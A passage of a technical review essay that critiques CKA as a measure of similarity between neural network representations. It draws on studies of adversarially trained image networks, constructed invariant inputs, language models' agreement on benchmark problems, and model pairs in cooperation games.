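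Kornblith and colleagues had already found a CKA slightly above 0.8 between the first layers of trained and untrained networks. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* found values near 1 in a ResNet-18 trained with Adam, a method that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Training lasted 4,000 passes through the data, continuing long after the network had fitted nearly every training image. Late in training, the first layer was more similar to its random starting point than it had been earlier, when the network did best on new images. The layer was almost as similar to a different random starting point, so the score didn't depend on traces of the original weights.

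This return toward random representations occurred only in sufficiently wide networks, and it disappeared when the team effectively switched off Adam's adjustment of step sizes. Plain gradient descent didn't produce it either, though the first layer's scores stayed very high throughout. The paper defines standard CKA and averages it over batches of 512 images, which may inflate the scores. Using more images made no significant difference, so any inflation was probably small.

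The same experiments also compared function. At many points during training, the team trained a new linear probe on the first layer. They then measured how often two probes gave the same answer on images made by blending training images in different proportions. Agreement between probes varied over a wider range than CKA did. Late in training, the probes also resembled those of the random network for a while, but by the end they could differ again. So the first layer's usefulness for the task kept changing while CKA barely moved. The paper acknowledges that some of the variation may come from randomness in training the probes.

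### A few images can decide the score

Debiasing also doesn't prevent a few extreme inputs from causing high scores. Nguyen and colleagues used a debiased estimator and the full test set, and still traced the runs of similar layers to a few hundred images.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether background color was responsible by filling each image with the color of its top left pixel. In a network that responded strongly to blue backgrounds, solid blue images produced larger activations than the original photographs, while solid white images did not. A network with another random seed showed the reverse.

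The team could also prevent the runs by adding a penalty during training whenever one principal component held more than 20% of a layer's variance. This didn't reduce accuracy, and even raised it slightly on CIFAR-100. Randomly altering the colors of training images also weakened the runs.

The pattern can also change with the test images. Training runs on CIFAR-10 looked much the same on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on CIFAR-100, but very different on scans of lymph node tissue.

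### The same networks on different images

Even when no single image dominates, broad categories can. Suppose two networks arrange ten classes in the same way, and this arrangement accounts for half of the variance in each, spread equally over nine directions. The other half distinguishes images within a class, and the networks do this in completely unrelated ways, each using 200 equally important directions. With many inputs, the spectral form of CKA gives

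$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{0.5^2/9}{0.5^2/9 + 0.5^2/200} \approx 0.96$$

If we use only images from one class, the shared arrangement disappears and the score falls to about zero. Both scores are correct for their inputs. Two such networks could be equally good at telling dogs from cars but differ greatly in how well they tell dog breeds apart.

*Dogs aren't Cars* (2026) describes winning entries to a challenge on comparing representations at the ICLR machine learning conference. When image networks were compared on images from many categories, those with the lowest capacity had the highest CKA scores. The paper suggests that these networks lack room for distinctive representations and rely on the category information that any competent classifier needs. On images of dog breeds only, differences between network designs emerged that the broad categories had hidden.

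In a much larger comparison, *Training objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2024) measured how consistent CKA scores are across sets of images. They computed CKA between every pair of 64 image models on 23 datasets, then correlated the pairs' scores on one dataset with their scores on another. The average correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124, so pairs that are relatively similar on one dataset tend to be relatively similar on others, but with many exceptions. Scores were most consistent among models that had learned from images without labels, and least consistent between models trained on class labels and models trained to match images with text.

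The relationship between CKA and accuracy also depended on the dataset. On datasets covering a single domain, such as flowers, pairs of models with high CKA tended to have similar accuracies. On ImageNet this relationship was weak, and many pairs had low CKA even though both models were accurate. On specialized images, including medical scans, there was little or no relationship.

### Checks to run before interpreting a score

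Debiasing is the easiest precaution, but it isn't enough when researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score, as they often do. The more pairs they compare, the higher the best score will be by chance, even if each score is unbiased. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for this by repeatedly shuffling how inputs are matched between the two networks and rerunning the whole search each time. They set the observed result to zero unless it exceeds a high percentile of the shuffled results, and rescale it so that a perfect match still scores 1.

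Gröger and colleagues applied this method to reports that large networks increasingly represent the world alike, even when some process images and others process text. The apparent convergence largely disappeared for CKA and similar measures, but agreement about which inputs are nearest neighbors remained. This suggests that wider and deeper networks had scored higher on CKA and similar measures partly by chance. The method works with any similarity measure, and switching to Procrustes distance doesn't remove the need for it, because they found that width also affects the Procrustes baseline. Published CKA scores between language models may be inflated in the same way if the researchers used few texts and didn't debias CKA.

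A shuffled baseline is still too lenient for claims about learning. It represents networks with no relationship, and two untrained networks given the same images can easily score above it. Such claims need a comparison with untrained networks of the same design, on the same inputs. It is safer to randomize the networks in more than one way, since noise and shuffled weights led to opposite results in the third block of ResNet-18.

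The remaining checks vary the inputs used to compute the score. Removing the 1% and then the 10% of inputs with the largest activations shows whether a few inputs determine the score. Recomputing it within single categories shows whether the networks' representations share any structure finer than the categories themselves. If the claim is about how networks handle a particular kind of input, such as medical scans, the score should be computed on inputs of that kind.

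## Image networks with matching scores and different robustness or predictions

Researchers usually compute CKA on ordinary test images, so the score gives little information about how a network responds to deliberately altered images. Two networks can score close to 1 on ordinary test images and still react very differently to small changes in the input, or predict different classes for the same unaltered image. Experiments on trained image networks have found both kinds of difference, though some of the differences are small or have more than one possible explanation.

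### Adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input with a small change chosen to make a network's prediction wrong. To make one, an attacker searches for the change $\delta$ that raises the network's loss the most without exceeding a size limit $\epsilon$:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label and $f$ the network. Adversarial training repeats this search throughout training and teaches the network to label the altered images correctly. The network then resists changes of roughly the size used in training, but it is usually somewhat less accurate on unaltered images.

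In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025), a 50-layer ResNet given ordinary training on ImageNet classified 75.8% of unaltered photographs correctly, but only 26.0% under attack with $\epsilon = 0.25$. After adversarial training at $\epsilon = 0.25$, it classified 74.1% of unaltered photographs correctly and 67.4% under the same attack. Training against much larger changes, at $\epsilon = 3$, reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs to 62.8%.

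### Inputs that a network represents identically

Adversarial attacks look for small changes in the input that have a large effect. We can also look for large changes that have almost no effect. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, call two inputs identically represented if a given network assigns them almost the same representation. For a network $m_1$ and a small tolerance $\tau$, the condition is

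$$\frac{\|m_1(x') - m_1(x)\|}{\|m_1(x)\|} \le \tau$$

Such inputs are easy to find because a network discards much of the information in its input. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, but the layer before the output of a standard ResNet-18 has only 512 units, so many different images can produce nearly the same activations.

Gradient descent finds them by adjusting the image and leaving the network's weights alone:

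1. Take a real image $x$ and record its representation $m_1(x)$.
2. Start a second image $x'$ from random pixel values.
3. Compute the distance $\|m_1(x') - m_1(x)\|$ and its gradient with respect to each pixel of $x'$.
4. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that shrinks the distance, and repeat.

The finished image has almost the same representation as the original in $m_1$, so $m_1$ almost always predicts the same class for both. The procedure does not require the two images to look alike to a person or to have similar representations in another network.

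Nanda and colleagues then feed both sets of images to a second network, $m_2$. If $X$ is the set of originals and $X'$ the set of constructed images, their shared-invariance score is the linear CKA between $m_2(X)$ and $m_2(X')$. It is high when changes that don't affect the representation in the first network, $m_1$, don't affect the one in $m_2$ either. Swapping the two networks can change the score, because $m_2$ may be invariant to every change that $m_1$ is invariant to, while $m_1$ responds to some changes that $m_2$ doesn't.

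### The same CKA with different invariances

Nanda and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds, some normally and some adversarially, and compared the layers just before the output. They used 1,000 training images and averaged over five runs. The agreement rates in the table are for the constructed images.

| Images constructed for | Network tested | CKA on real images | Shared-invariance score | Agreement |
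|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, seed 1 | Ordinary, seed 2 | 0.967 | 0.562 | 35% |
| Ordinary, seed 2 | Ordinary, seed 1 | 0.967 | 0.605 | 52% |
| Adversarial, seed 1 | Adversarial, seed 2 | 0.937 | 0.939 | 90% |
| Adversarial, seed 2 | Adversarial, seed 1 | 0.937 | 0.934 | 89% |
| Adversarial | Ordinary | 0.536 | 0.509 | 56% |
| Ordinary | Adversarial | 0.536 | 0.405 | 14% |

The ordinary pair had the highest CKA, yet the two networks agreed on only about a third to a half of the constructed images. They must agree far more often on real images, because an ordinary ResNet-18 in the same paper reached 95.0% accuracy, and two networks that accurate agree on at least 90% of the test images. The adversarially trained pair had a slightly lower CKA but agreed on about 90% of the constructed images. The pair with the higher CKA was therefore not the pair with the more similar robustness.

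This is a failure of sensitivity if function includes the response to altered inputs, but it isn't evidence that the ordinary networks differ on normal photographs. The search began from random pixels and, for ordinary networks, tends to change the starting image's appearance very little, so most of the constructed images probably looked like noise. Such images have no correct class, and no user would submit one by accident. But an attacker could submit one deliberately, and the disagreement shows that the two networks are vulnerable to different manipulations.

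The agreement rates also come from a single pair of networks for each kind of training. The gap between 35% and 52% for two networks that differ only in their seeds suggests that another pair could give noticeably different rates, but the difference from 90% is too large for this to matter much.

The shared-invariance scores also depend on how the search chooses among the many possible images. In a worst-case version, Nanda and colleagues looked for images that kept the first network's representation fixed while moving the second network's as far as possible. The score fell below 0.1 for every pair, including the adversarially trained one. Two networks that treat nearly all the randomly found images alike can therefore still differ on images chosen to separate them. Nanda and colleagues set the worst-case version aside because it gives almost the same score to every pair.

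As a check, they measured how much they had to change a real image to separate two networks in this way. The adversarially trained pair needed an average change of about 17, measured as a distance between pixel values, and the ordinary pair about 8.6. They took this as confirmation that the adversarially trained pair shares more invariances. But the results for the mixed pair suggest that the distance depends mainly on whether the network whose representation has to move is robust. Separating that pair took a change of 19.3 when the search had to move the adversarially trained network's representation, and 7.4 when it had to move the ordinary network's. The 19.3 was the largest change for any pair, even though it came from the direction with the lower shared-invariance score. The agreement rates are therefore better evidence for the measure than these distances.

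### Robust to the same attacks in different ways

In the mixed pair, images constructed for the adversarially trained network carried over to the ordinary one better than the reverse, a difference CKA can't show because it is symmetric. Nanda and colleagues repeated the comparison with a third network that had received a weaker form of adversarial training. Under attack, the three networks still gave the right class 0%, 34.6% and 51.5% of the time. In every pairing, images constructed for the more robust network carried over better. Between the two robust networks, for example, the scores were 0.93 and 0.86, while CKA was 0.89 in both directions.

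Equally robust networks can also have different invariances. TRADES and MART are training methods that protect against the same kind of attack as standard adversarial training. ResNet-18 networks trained with any of the three methods had similar accuracy on clean images and under attack. But most of their shared-invariance scores were only around 0.5, compared with more than 0.9 for two networks that both received standard adversarial training. The scores were much higher for VGG16, an older convolutional design, so the result also depends on the architecture.

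In ordinary networks that differed only in their seeds, corresponding early layers shared more invariances than corresponding late ones. With adversarial training, the shared-invariance scores stayed high throughout the network. So although CKA successfully matches corresponding layers across seeds, those layers don't necessarily ignore the same changes in the input.

### Why Nanda and colleagues think activations aren't enough

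Invariance describes how a network responds when its input changes. CKA uses only the activations that a fixed set of inputs produces, and Nanda and colleagues argue that no measure of this kind can establish invariance. They rely on a central result from causality research, that observational data alone cannot determine what an intervention will do. To learn whether a network ignores some change, an experimenter has to make the change and run the network again.

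The conclusion is right, but it doesn't require the theory of causality. A network is a deterministic function, and its activations on a finite set of inputs don't determine its activations on other inputs. Two networks can match perfectly on 10,000 photographs and still have unrelated representations of every other image.

The problem comes from the choice of inputs rather than the CKA formula, since the shared-invariance score is itself a CKA score. Suppose two networks have identical representations of real images, but the second has unrelated representations of images constructed for the first. If half of the inputs in a CKA comparison were such constructed images, the earlier approximation of $(1-f)^2$ would give a score of about 0.25 instead of 1. Researchers could therefore keep CKA and add the relevant altered images to their test set. They would still need to know which alterations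 matter, and constructing images from the networks themselves is one way to find some. The shared-invariance score also has CKA's other weaknesses, such as sensitivity to a few extreme images.

Nanda and colleagues also argue that a symmetric score can't show when one network shares all of another's invariances but the reverse isn't true. For example, a network that gives every input the same representation has every invariance that any other network has, but the other network lacks some of its invariances. Shared invariances also aren't valuable in themselves, since this network would be useless as a classifier.

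### Ears, tails and robust networks

Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) developed a similar method at the same time in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, but they started from a different concern, that features in photographs tend to occur together. In his blog post *A better index of similarity*, Jones imagines one network with a unit that detects cats' ears and another with a unit that detects cats' tails. Most photographs of cats show both, so the two units fire on nearly the same images.

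When each network's representation is a single unit, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the two units. Suppose one unit detects cats' tails and the other detects a different part of the cat. If half of the photographs show cats, and each unit fires independently on 95% of the cat photographs and on no others, the correlation is 0.90 and CKA is 0.82. The networks would still give opposite answers on a cat with only its tail hidden.

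To separate such features, Jones and colleagues began their search from a real image of another class instead of random pixels. If the starting image is a toucan and the target is a cat, gradient descent changes the toucan until the network represents it the way it represents the cat. In the idealized case, the tail-detecting network produces a toucan with a cat's tail but not its ears. They then computed CKA between the network used to make these inverted images and other networks, on a set of the images. This differs slightly from the calculation by Nanda and colleagues, who compared one network's representations of the original and constructed images.

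CKA between nine network designs averaged 0.67 on ordinary ImageNet photographs but was much lower on the inverted images. Jones and colleagues conclude that researchers overestimate how similar networks are because features occur together in the same photograph.

Real inverted images are less clear-cut than the toucan example. Klabunde and colleagues found that inverted images from ordinary networks look almost exactly like the starting image, whereas those from adversarially trained networks show recognizable parts of the target, such as a fish's fins. A change too small for a person to notice could move an ordinary network's representation from one image's to another's. The low scores between ordinary networks may therefore come more from adversarial changes that don't transfer between networks than from differences in features such as ears and tails.

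Among adversarially trained networks, the more robust a network was, the more similar it was to every other design that Jones and colleagues tested, whatever the other network's robustness. They proposed that robust training restricts networks so strongly that different designs converge on the same representations. If so, studying one robust network would reveal a lot about all the others.

The inversion method may cause part of this increase. Small changes to an image barely affect a robust network's representation, so gradient descent has to add visible features of the target. Any competent classifier is likely to respond to those features, so high similarity on these images is weaker evidence than it first appears that the networks process images in the same way.

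### Representations converged while predictions drifted apart

Klabunde and colleagues tested the claim that robust networks converge on one common solution by checking whether they make the same predictions, as they should if the claim is true. They compared seven convolutional architectures on ImageNet at robustness levels from $\epsilon = 0$ (ordinary training) to $\epsilon = 3$, pairing only networks at the same level.

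On ordinary photographs, representations in the layer before the output grew more similar as robustness increased. This held for linear CKA, Procrustes similarity, the overlap between each image's ten nearest neighbors, and a measure comparing the topology of the two point clouds. Yet on average, the networks agreed on the top class less often. Comparing full class probabilities also showed that predictions don't converge. CKA was therefore insensitive to the growing disagreement between the networks' predictions.

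Accuracy also fell, which complicates the comparison. Across the seven designs, it averaged 75.6% after ordinary training and 63.0% at $\epsilon = 3$. Two networks agree on a wrong answer only if they make the same mistake, so less accurate networks usually agree less even if their mistakes are no more varied. Klabunde and colleagues checked that differences in accuracy between the networks didn't force the drop in agreement, and agreement was well below the highest possible value. They also report that agreement rose relative to the range between the lowest and highest possible values.

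Both can be true because the minimum possible agreement depends on accuracy. Two networks that are each 75.6% accurate must agree on at least 51% of the images, while two with 63% accuracy must agree on only 26%. If agreement dropped from 80% for the first pair to 75% for the second, it would still rise from 59% to 66% of the way up the possible range. Klabunde and colleagues consider the bottom of the range unrealistic, because it assumes that the networks overlap as little as possible in what they get right and never make the same mistake. Their results contradict the claim that robust networks make the same predictions, but don't establish that the networks' mistakes became more different.

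The convergence of representations was also less general than Jones and colleagues had suggested. When the team used ordinary images from CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only the overlap of nearest neighbors rose significantly with robustness. The other measures, including CKA, showed no significant relationship. On inverted images, representations became more similar with robustness on all three datasets, and predictions did so on at least ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

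### Do the networks differ on the images they disagree about?

Two robust networks might represent most images similarly and predict the same classes for them, but represent the rest differently. An overall CKA score could hide this difference. To test this at $\epsilon = 3$, Klabunde and colleagues split the ImageNet photographs by whether two networks agreed on the class, then computed CKA separately for each group.

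The images with conflicting predictions had more similar representations according to CKA, Procrustes similarity and the topological measure. Only their nearest-neighbor overlap was lower, typically by less than one neighbor in ten.

The sizes of the two groups could affect this comparison, and the paper doesn't mention matching them. Standard CKA is higher by chance when there are fewer inputs. If the agreement rate is above 50%, the conflicting images are the smaller group, so chance would inflate their score more, and they are the group that scored higher. For unrelated representations with 100 effective dimensions each, the shuffling formula gives a chance score of 0.014 on 7,000 images and 0.033 on 3,000, a negligible difference, but 0.33 on 300 images.

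Using few inputs also inflates Procrustes similarity. The topological measure sums discrepancies across points, so a smaller group may get a smaller total unless the researchers sample equal numbers from each group. The nearest-neighbor result is harder to attribute to group size. Ten neighbors make up a larger share of a small group, which should increase overlap, but overlap was lower for the conflicting images.

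The groups probably also differ in their mix of classes, because some classes are much easier to confuse than others. A fairer test would draw a random sample of the agreed images, matched to the conflicting ones in size and class mix. Without that test, the higher scores for conflicting images aren't convincing. The weaker conclusion, that these images don't have drastically different representations, is better supported because the gap was also small on the nearest-neighbor measure.

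### Retraining only the classifier

If the representations are similar but the predictions differ, the difference may arise in the last layer, which turns the representation into a class. Klabunde and colleagues removed that layer from the networks trained at $\epsilon = 3$, froze the rest, and trained a new linear classifier on each representation for 30 passes through the ImageNet training set.

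The new classifiers agreed with one another more often than the original ones had, and more often than those of ordinary networks. The exception was a cluster of pairs involving ResNet-18, whose new classifier performed poorly. The new classifiers were less accurate overall than the originals and lost some robustness. Lower accuracy usually reduces agreement, which makes the increase more impressive.

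CKA was a reasonable guide to function in the sense of what the representations made available, but a poor guide to what the finished networks predicted. The algebra allows this mismatch, and here it arose in networks that nobody had edited to produce it.

Klabunde and colleagues suggest that the original classifiers hadn't finished converging. Earlier research found that layers closer to the input converge first, so each classifier may have had a stable representation to work with only late in training. That is plausible, but the new classifiers also learned from standard training images, whereas the original ones had learned from adversarially altered images. Training a new classifier on altered images, using the same fixed representation, would show which of the two changes restored the agreement.

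Similarity is also easiest to find in the layer before the output. Balogh and Jelasity (2023), who compared robust networks by stitching them together, note that final layers are easy to match because they depend mostly on the task, which the networks share.

### Changing what each unit does without changing CKA

In all these comparisons, the researchers could observe the differences between networks but not control them. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) instead changed one aspect of training and measured the effects. The paper has two versions, subtitled "A Missing Component for Interpretability" and "A critique of similarity analysis in neuroscience".

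The team trained small convolutional networks on MNIST digits, each with a layer of 800 units just before the output. In half of the networks, an additional loss term encouraged these units to specialize. It assigned each unit to the digit that activated it most, then made units with the same preferred digit respond more alike and units with different preferences respond less alike. The team trained 20 networks of each kind, with different random seeds.

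CKA relative to the baseline networks was 0.976 for both the baseline and the specialized networks. The baseline figure presumably compares networks with different seeds, since a network's CKA with itself is exactly 1. If so, specialization changed the representation no more than a change of seed did, as measured by CKA. Procrustes similarity and representational similarity analysis didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of network either. The team computed CKA on only 500 images, which raises some concern about inflation, but this would affect both kinds of network. It also can't explain a score this high if the digit representations have only a few dozen effective dimensions.

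Rotating a representation doesn't change its CKA with other representations, which helps explain the result. Suppose one unit responds only to zeros and another only to ones. Rotating the representation by 45 degrees gives two units that each respond to both digits, but CKA between the original and rotated versions is still exactly 1. CKA therefore can't show which individual units in a layer respond to which inputs.

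Bertram and colleagues use a measure that compares how units are arranged. They place units that respond similarly to the images close together, then compare the shape of the resulting cloud across networks. The measured similarity between networks fell from 0.958 to 0.502 with specialization. This drop confirms that the intervention worked, but it doesn't independently test the new measure, because the added loss term acts directly on the similarity between units.

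The networks also differed in which units contributed to each prediction. To estimate a unit's contribution, the team multiplied its activation by the class logit's sensitivity to small changes in that activation. The baseline networks spread contributions more evenly across units, with an average entropy of 5.919, compared with 5.756 for the specialized networks. Assuming natural logarithms, these values are equivalent to using about 372 and 316 units equally. Contributions for different digits also overlapped less in the specialized networks (0.407, compared with 0.463). These differences are statistically reliable but moderate, and they concern the networks' internal workings rather than their answers.

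### How large was the difference in behavior?

To compare behavior on unfamiliar inputs, Bertram and colleagues blurred the test digits. At the three strongest levels of blur, average accuracy was 31.8% for the baseline networks and 28.2% for the specialized ones, a statistically significant difference. The individual levels give a less impressive picture:

| Width of blur | Baseline accuracy | Specialized accuracy |
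|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 98.3% |
| 2 | 87.0% | 87.3% |
| 3 | 62.1% | 61.0% |
| 4 | 43.2% | 38.7% |
| 5 | 30.5% | 25.6% |
| 6 | 21.6% | 20.4% |

No single level of blur produced a significant difference. The specialized networks did slightly better at the mildest level, where both kinds were still useful. The gap appeared only once most predictions were wrong, and by the strongest level both kinds were approaching the 10% accuracy expected from guessing. Averaged over all five levels, the gap is 2.3 percentage points instead of 3.6.

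Accuracy on clean digits differed significantly, although the team describes it as approximately constant. It fell from 98.6% to 98.3%, so the error rate rose from 1.4% to 1.7%, an increase of about a fifth.

This experiment is strong evidence that CKA can miss a reorganization of individual units. It is much weaker evidence that CKA misses differences in behavior than the results of Nanda and colleagues, whose two ordinary networks disagreed on about half or more of the constructed images. The experiment also doesn't show what caused the loss of accuracy under blur, because the additional loss term changed how units were grouped, how sharply they responded, and how they were connected. Bertram and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate these effects, and that deeper networks might behave differently.

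They also asked how many units are needed for a high CKA score. They selected about 100 units from a much larger population, either spread across the whole range of response types or concentrated in ten tight groups, and computed CKA between each selection and the full population. For a network trained on videos, the scores were 0.93 for the spread-out selection and 0.89 for the concentrated one. For a vision transformer, they were 0.85 and 0.96, so leaving out most types of unit did not reliably lower the score.

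In these two networks, the small selections also kept most of the information about the stimuli. A classifier that assigns each stimulus to the most common class among its nearest neighbors scored 1.00 on both selections from the video network, and 0.90 and 0.87 on those from the transformer. The high CKA scores therefore accurately reflected the information available, and failed only to show which kinds of unit carried it. In recordings from mouse visual cortex, the same classifier's average score fell from 0.80 to 0.20 between the two selections while CKA stayed at 0.92 or 0.93. This drop suggests that CKA was seriously insensitive to the difference between the selections, but each average covers only five runs and has a standard deviation of 0.40, which is too much variation for a firm conclusion.

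## Language models with similar representations and different answers

Klabunde and colleagues found that robust image networks can have slightly more similar representations of the photographs they classify differently than of those they classify the same way. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) report a similar pattern in language models and conclude that models can represent a problem similarly without reasoning about it similarly. Some of their evidence holds up, but several of their highest scores come from groups of problems that are too small or too different in content to compare.

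### Sixteen models and 800 problems

Usama and Chang tested 16 language models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They took 200 problems from each of four test sets: GSM8K (mathematical word problems), ARC-Challenge (science questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and HellaSwag (everyday situations to complete). For each problem, they recorded each model's activations at the last token of the input, just before it began to answer, so each representation has one row per problem.

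The main results are averages over all 91 pairs of the 14 smaller models. A problem counts as hard if at most four of the 14 models solved it, and as easy if at least ten did.

| What the score covers | CKA |
|---|---|
| Hard problems (201) | 0.897 |
| Easy problems (224) | 0.830 |
| Problems on which the two models gave the same answer | 0.906 |
| Problems on which they gave different answers | 0.951 |
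| Layers before correctness becomes decodable | 0.875 |
| Layers after that point | 0.274 |

Correctness becomes decodable at the first layer where a probe does better than chance at predicting whether the model will answer correctly.

Taken at face value, the first four rows show that CKA is not sensitive enough, because its scores are higher where the models fail or disagree. In the last two rows, CKA does detect a difference between models.

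### Do hard problems really make models more alike?

Usama and Chang used standard CKA without debiasing. They suggest that centering the activations reduces the inflation from small samples, but standard CKA already includes centering.

The inflation of CKA by small samples probably doesn't explain the gap between hard and easy problems, because the two groups are nearly the same size. For unrelated representations with 50 effective dimensions, chance would give a CKA of 0.25 on the hard problems and 0.22 on the easy ones. A check on four base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, also suggests this. Their CKA was 0.962 on the 173 problems that none of them solved and 0.827 on the 100 that all of them solved. Because the easy group was smaller, inflation should have raised its CKA more and narrowed the gap.

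The mix of problems is a more serious concern. Like the broad categories in the image comparisons, the four test sets are easy to tell apart, so a group with a balanced mix of them can get a high score just because both models separate them. Within single test sets, the gap between hard and easy problems was much less consistent:

| Test set | CKA on hard problems minus CKA on easy ones |
|---|---|
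| ARC-Challenge | +0.110 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.084 |
| HellaSwag | +0.007 |
| GSM8K | −0.122 |

The average of these four gaps is 0.02, compared with 0.067 when the test sets are pooled. Some of the pooled gap may therefore arise because the hard and easy groups contain different proportions of each test set.

Unequal numbers of hard and easy problems could produce gaps within test sets in either direction, including the reversal on mathematics. Usama and Chang don't report how many of the 200 problems in each test set were hard or easy. If one group had 20 problems and the other had 100, unrelated representations with ten effective dimensions would score 0.53 and 0.10 by chance. Usama and Chang suggest instead that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike. They acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the result and that it needs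 independent testing.

Other measures support the pooled result. The overlap between each problem's nearest neighbors in two models was 0.645 on hard problems and 0.584 on easy ones, and chance overlap is tiny for groups of this size. The gap also persisted, at 0.062, when the team extended the analysis to models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. So models seem somewhat more alike on the hard problems in this collection, but it isn't clear that difficulty is the cause.

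Usama and Chang propose that models spread their attention more evenly over the text of a hard problem, which makes their representations less distinctive. In six models, the correlation between how evenly attention was spread and how many models solved a problem was between −0.41 and −0.48. But attention can spread further over a longer text, so the correlation might partly reflect problem length. They didn't test whether changing the spread of attention changes CKA.

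### Different answers and higher scores

Usama and Chang's comparison of same and different answers seems like direct evidence that CKA does not track behavior. For each pair of models, they split the problems by whether the two answers matched and computed CKA separately on each group. CKA was higher on problems with different answers in 83 of the 91 pairs. It was 0.959 on problems that both models got wrong and 0.897 on problems that both got right.

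Unlike the hard and easy groups, the groups of problems with matching and different answers vary in size from one pair of models to another. Suppose two models agree on 600 problems and disagree on 200. With 50 effective dimensions, unrelated representations would score 0.08 on the first group and 0.25 on the second. The paper doesn't give the group sizes, so we can't tell how often the scores were inflated more for the problems with different answers.

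The two groups also differ in content. Mathematics probably makes up more of the disagreements, because two wrong answers to a calculation rarely match, whereas two wrong answers to a multiple-choice question often do. As with the image networks, a fair comparison would need groups matched in size and content. Without that, the scores of 0.951 and 0.906 show only that average scores can exceed 0.9 on problems where the models' answers differ, not that disagreement goes with greater similarity.

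CKA was 0.912 on the five problems that all 14 models solved, but this score is uninformative regardless of what the models do, because five problems are too few. Five centered points can span at most four dimensions, and a few points in a space with thousands of dimensions are often about equally far apart. If they are, their inner products form nearly the same matrix in every network, and CKA is close to 1 even for unrelated representations.

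### Random models scored higher than trained ones

Over all 800 problems, models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for the trained models. Sample size can't easily explain this difference, because both figures come from the same problems. Chance would contribute only about 0.06 for representations with 50 effective dimensions. Nearest neighbors also overlapped more in the random models, at 0.592 compared with 0.435.

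This is one of the most secure findings in the paper. Inputs can make the representations of random networks similar, as the image experiments showed, and here the effect was large enough for random networks to score higher than trained ones. A CKA of 0.8 between two language models is therefore not evidence that they have learned the same things. The 0.864 average and the 0.897 average on hard problems may cover different layers, so comparing them directly would be a mistake.

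Usama and Chang also report a CKA of 0.000 at the embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers before the model combines information across tokens. They attribute the zero to the models' different vocabularies. A simpler explanation is that prompts in a fixed format usually end with the same token. Every problem then has the same embedding at that position, so centering leaves a matrix of zeros and the score is meaningless.

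### The choice of layer

The drop from 0.875 to 0.274 is the clearest case in the paper of CKA detecting a difference between models. The standard estimator's bias raises scores, so it can't explain a low one. The difference between the early and late scores exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs. A researcher who measured only the earlier layers could conclude that the models work alike, but the later layers would lead to the opposite conclusion.

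The size of the drop is less certain, because the paper also gives an average CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. The two figures may come from different pairings of layers, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

A low late-layer score doesn't prove that the models reason differently either, because later layers prepare each model's next token, and models with different vocabularies may prepare the same answer in different ways. Separate late-layer scores for matching and conflicting answers would help distinguish these possibilities, but the team didn't report them. All the activations also come from before the model writes its first word, so if a model works through a problem in several written steps, the comparison leaves out much of its reasoning.

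*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) compares models before and after fine-tuning and also finds the largest drops in CKA in later layers. An average over all layers can hide such a drop.

### Removing the information about correctness

Usama and Chang also asked whether models use the information they share. A probe trained to predict one model's correctness predicted other models' correctness with 66% accuracy, only slightly better than always guessing the more common outcome. When the team removed the directions the probe used from the activations, 1.5% of the model's answers changed on the problems that every model had solved.

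There were only five such problems, so the fourteen models gave 70 answers in total, and 1.5% is about one changed answer. A larger test used problems that at least ten models had solved, with 60 to 100 problems for each of eight models. In that test, 5.5% of answers changed on average, with individual models ranging from 3% to 7%.

This result holds up better than the first, but the models may still use what they share. A direction that predicts correctness may only indicate how difficult a problem is, so removing it may not stop the model from solving the problem. The directions that the team removed may also overlap little with the large components that dominate CKA. To test whether shared structure matters, an experimenter would have to remove the components that two models share and compare the effect with that of removing other components of the same size.

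### Similar models cooperate better

In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) found a more consistent link between CKA and behavior. They tested 23 models from eight families in all 276 possible pairs, including each model with itself. The pairs played four games that reward cooperation and did four creative tasks.

In the word-guessing game, one model chose a secret word and gave its first letter and a one-word hint, and the other had to guess the word. In the public goods game, each model decided how much money to put into a shared pot, which grew by 30% before the models divided it equally. In divide-a-dollar, each model named a share, and both got nothing if the shares added up to more than a dollar. In the beauty contest, each model tried to pick a number close to two-thirds of the average of both choices.

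The team measured CKA separately from the games, using between 817 and 1,319 texts from each of four datasets. For each pair, they averaged the scores between every layer of one model and every layer of the other. They then estimated how results changed with CKA while allowing for the fact that some models do better than others with any partner. These are the estimated increases in the result as CKA rises from 0 to 1:

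| Game | WikiText | GSM8K | MATH | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word guessing | 88.2% | 58.0% | 63.3% | 59.4% |
| Public goods | 34.8% | 32.4% | 33.0% | 29.8% |
| Divide-a-dollar | 29.9% | 15.3% | 16.2% | 13.7% |
| Beauty contest | 4.5% | 4.7% | 4.2% | 3.4% |

All of these effects were statistically significant, but the observed scores did not span the full range from 0 to 1. On WikiText, a collection of encyclopedia articles, scores ranged from 0.106 to 0.92, and the expected number of correct guesses rose by 66.2% over that range.

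In the creative tasks, both models suggested ideas, and each then wrote its own text from the combined list. More similar pairs produced less varied texts. The effect was largest for haiku, where a rise in CKA from 0 to 1 was associated with about 3.4 fewer distinct poems out of ten. Similarity had no significant effect on the quality of the texts, as rated by another model.

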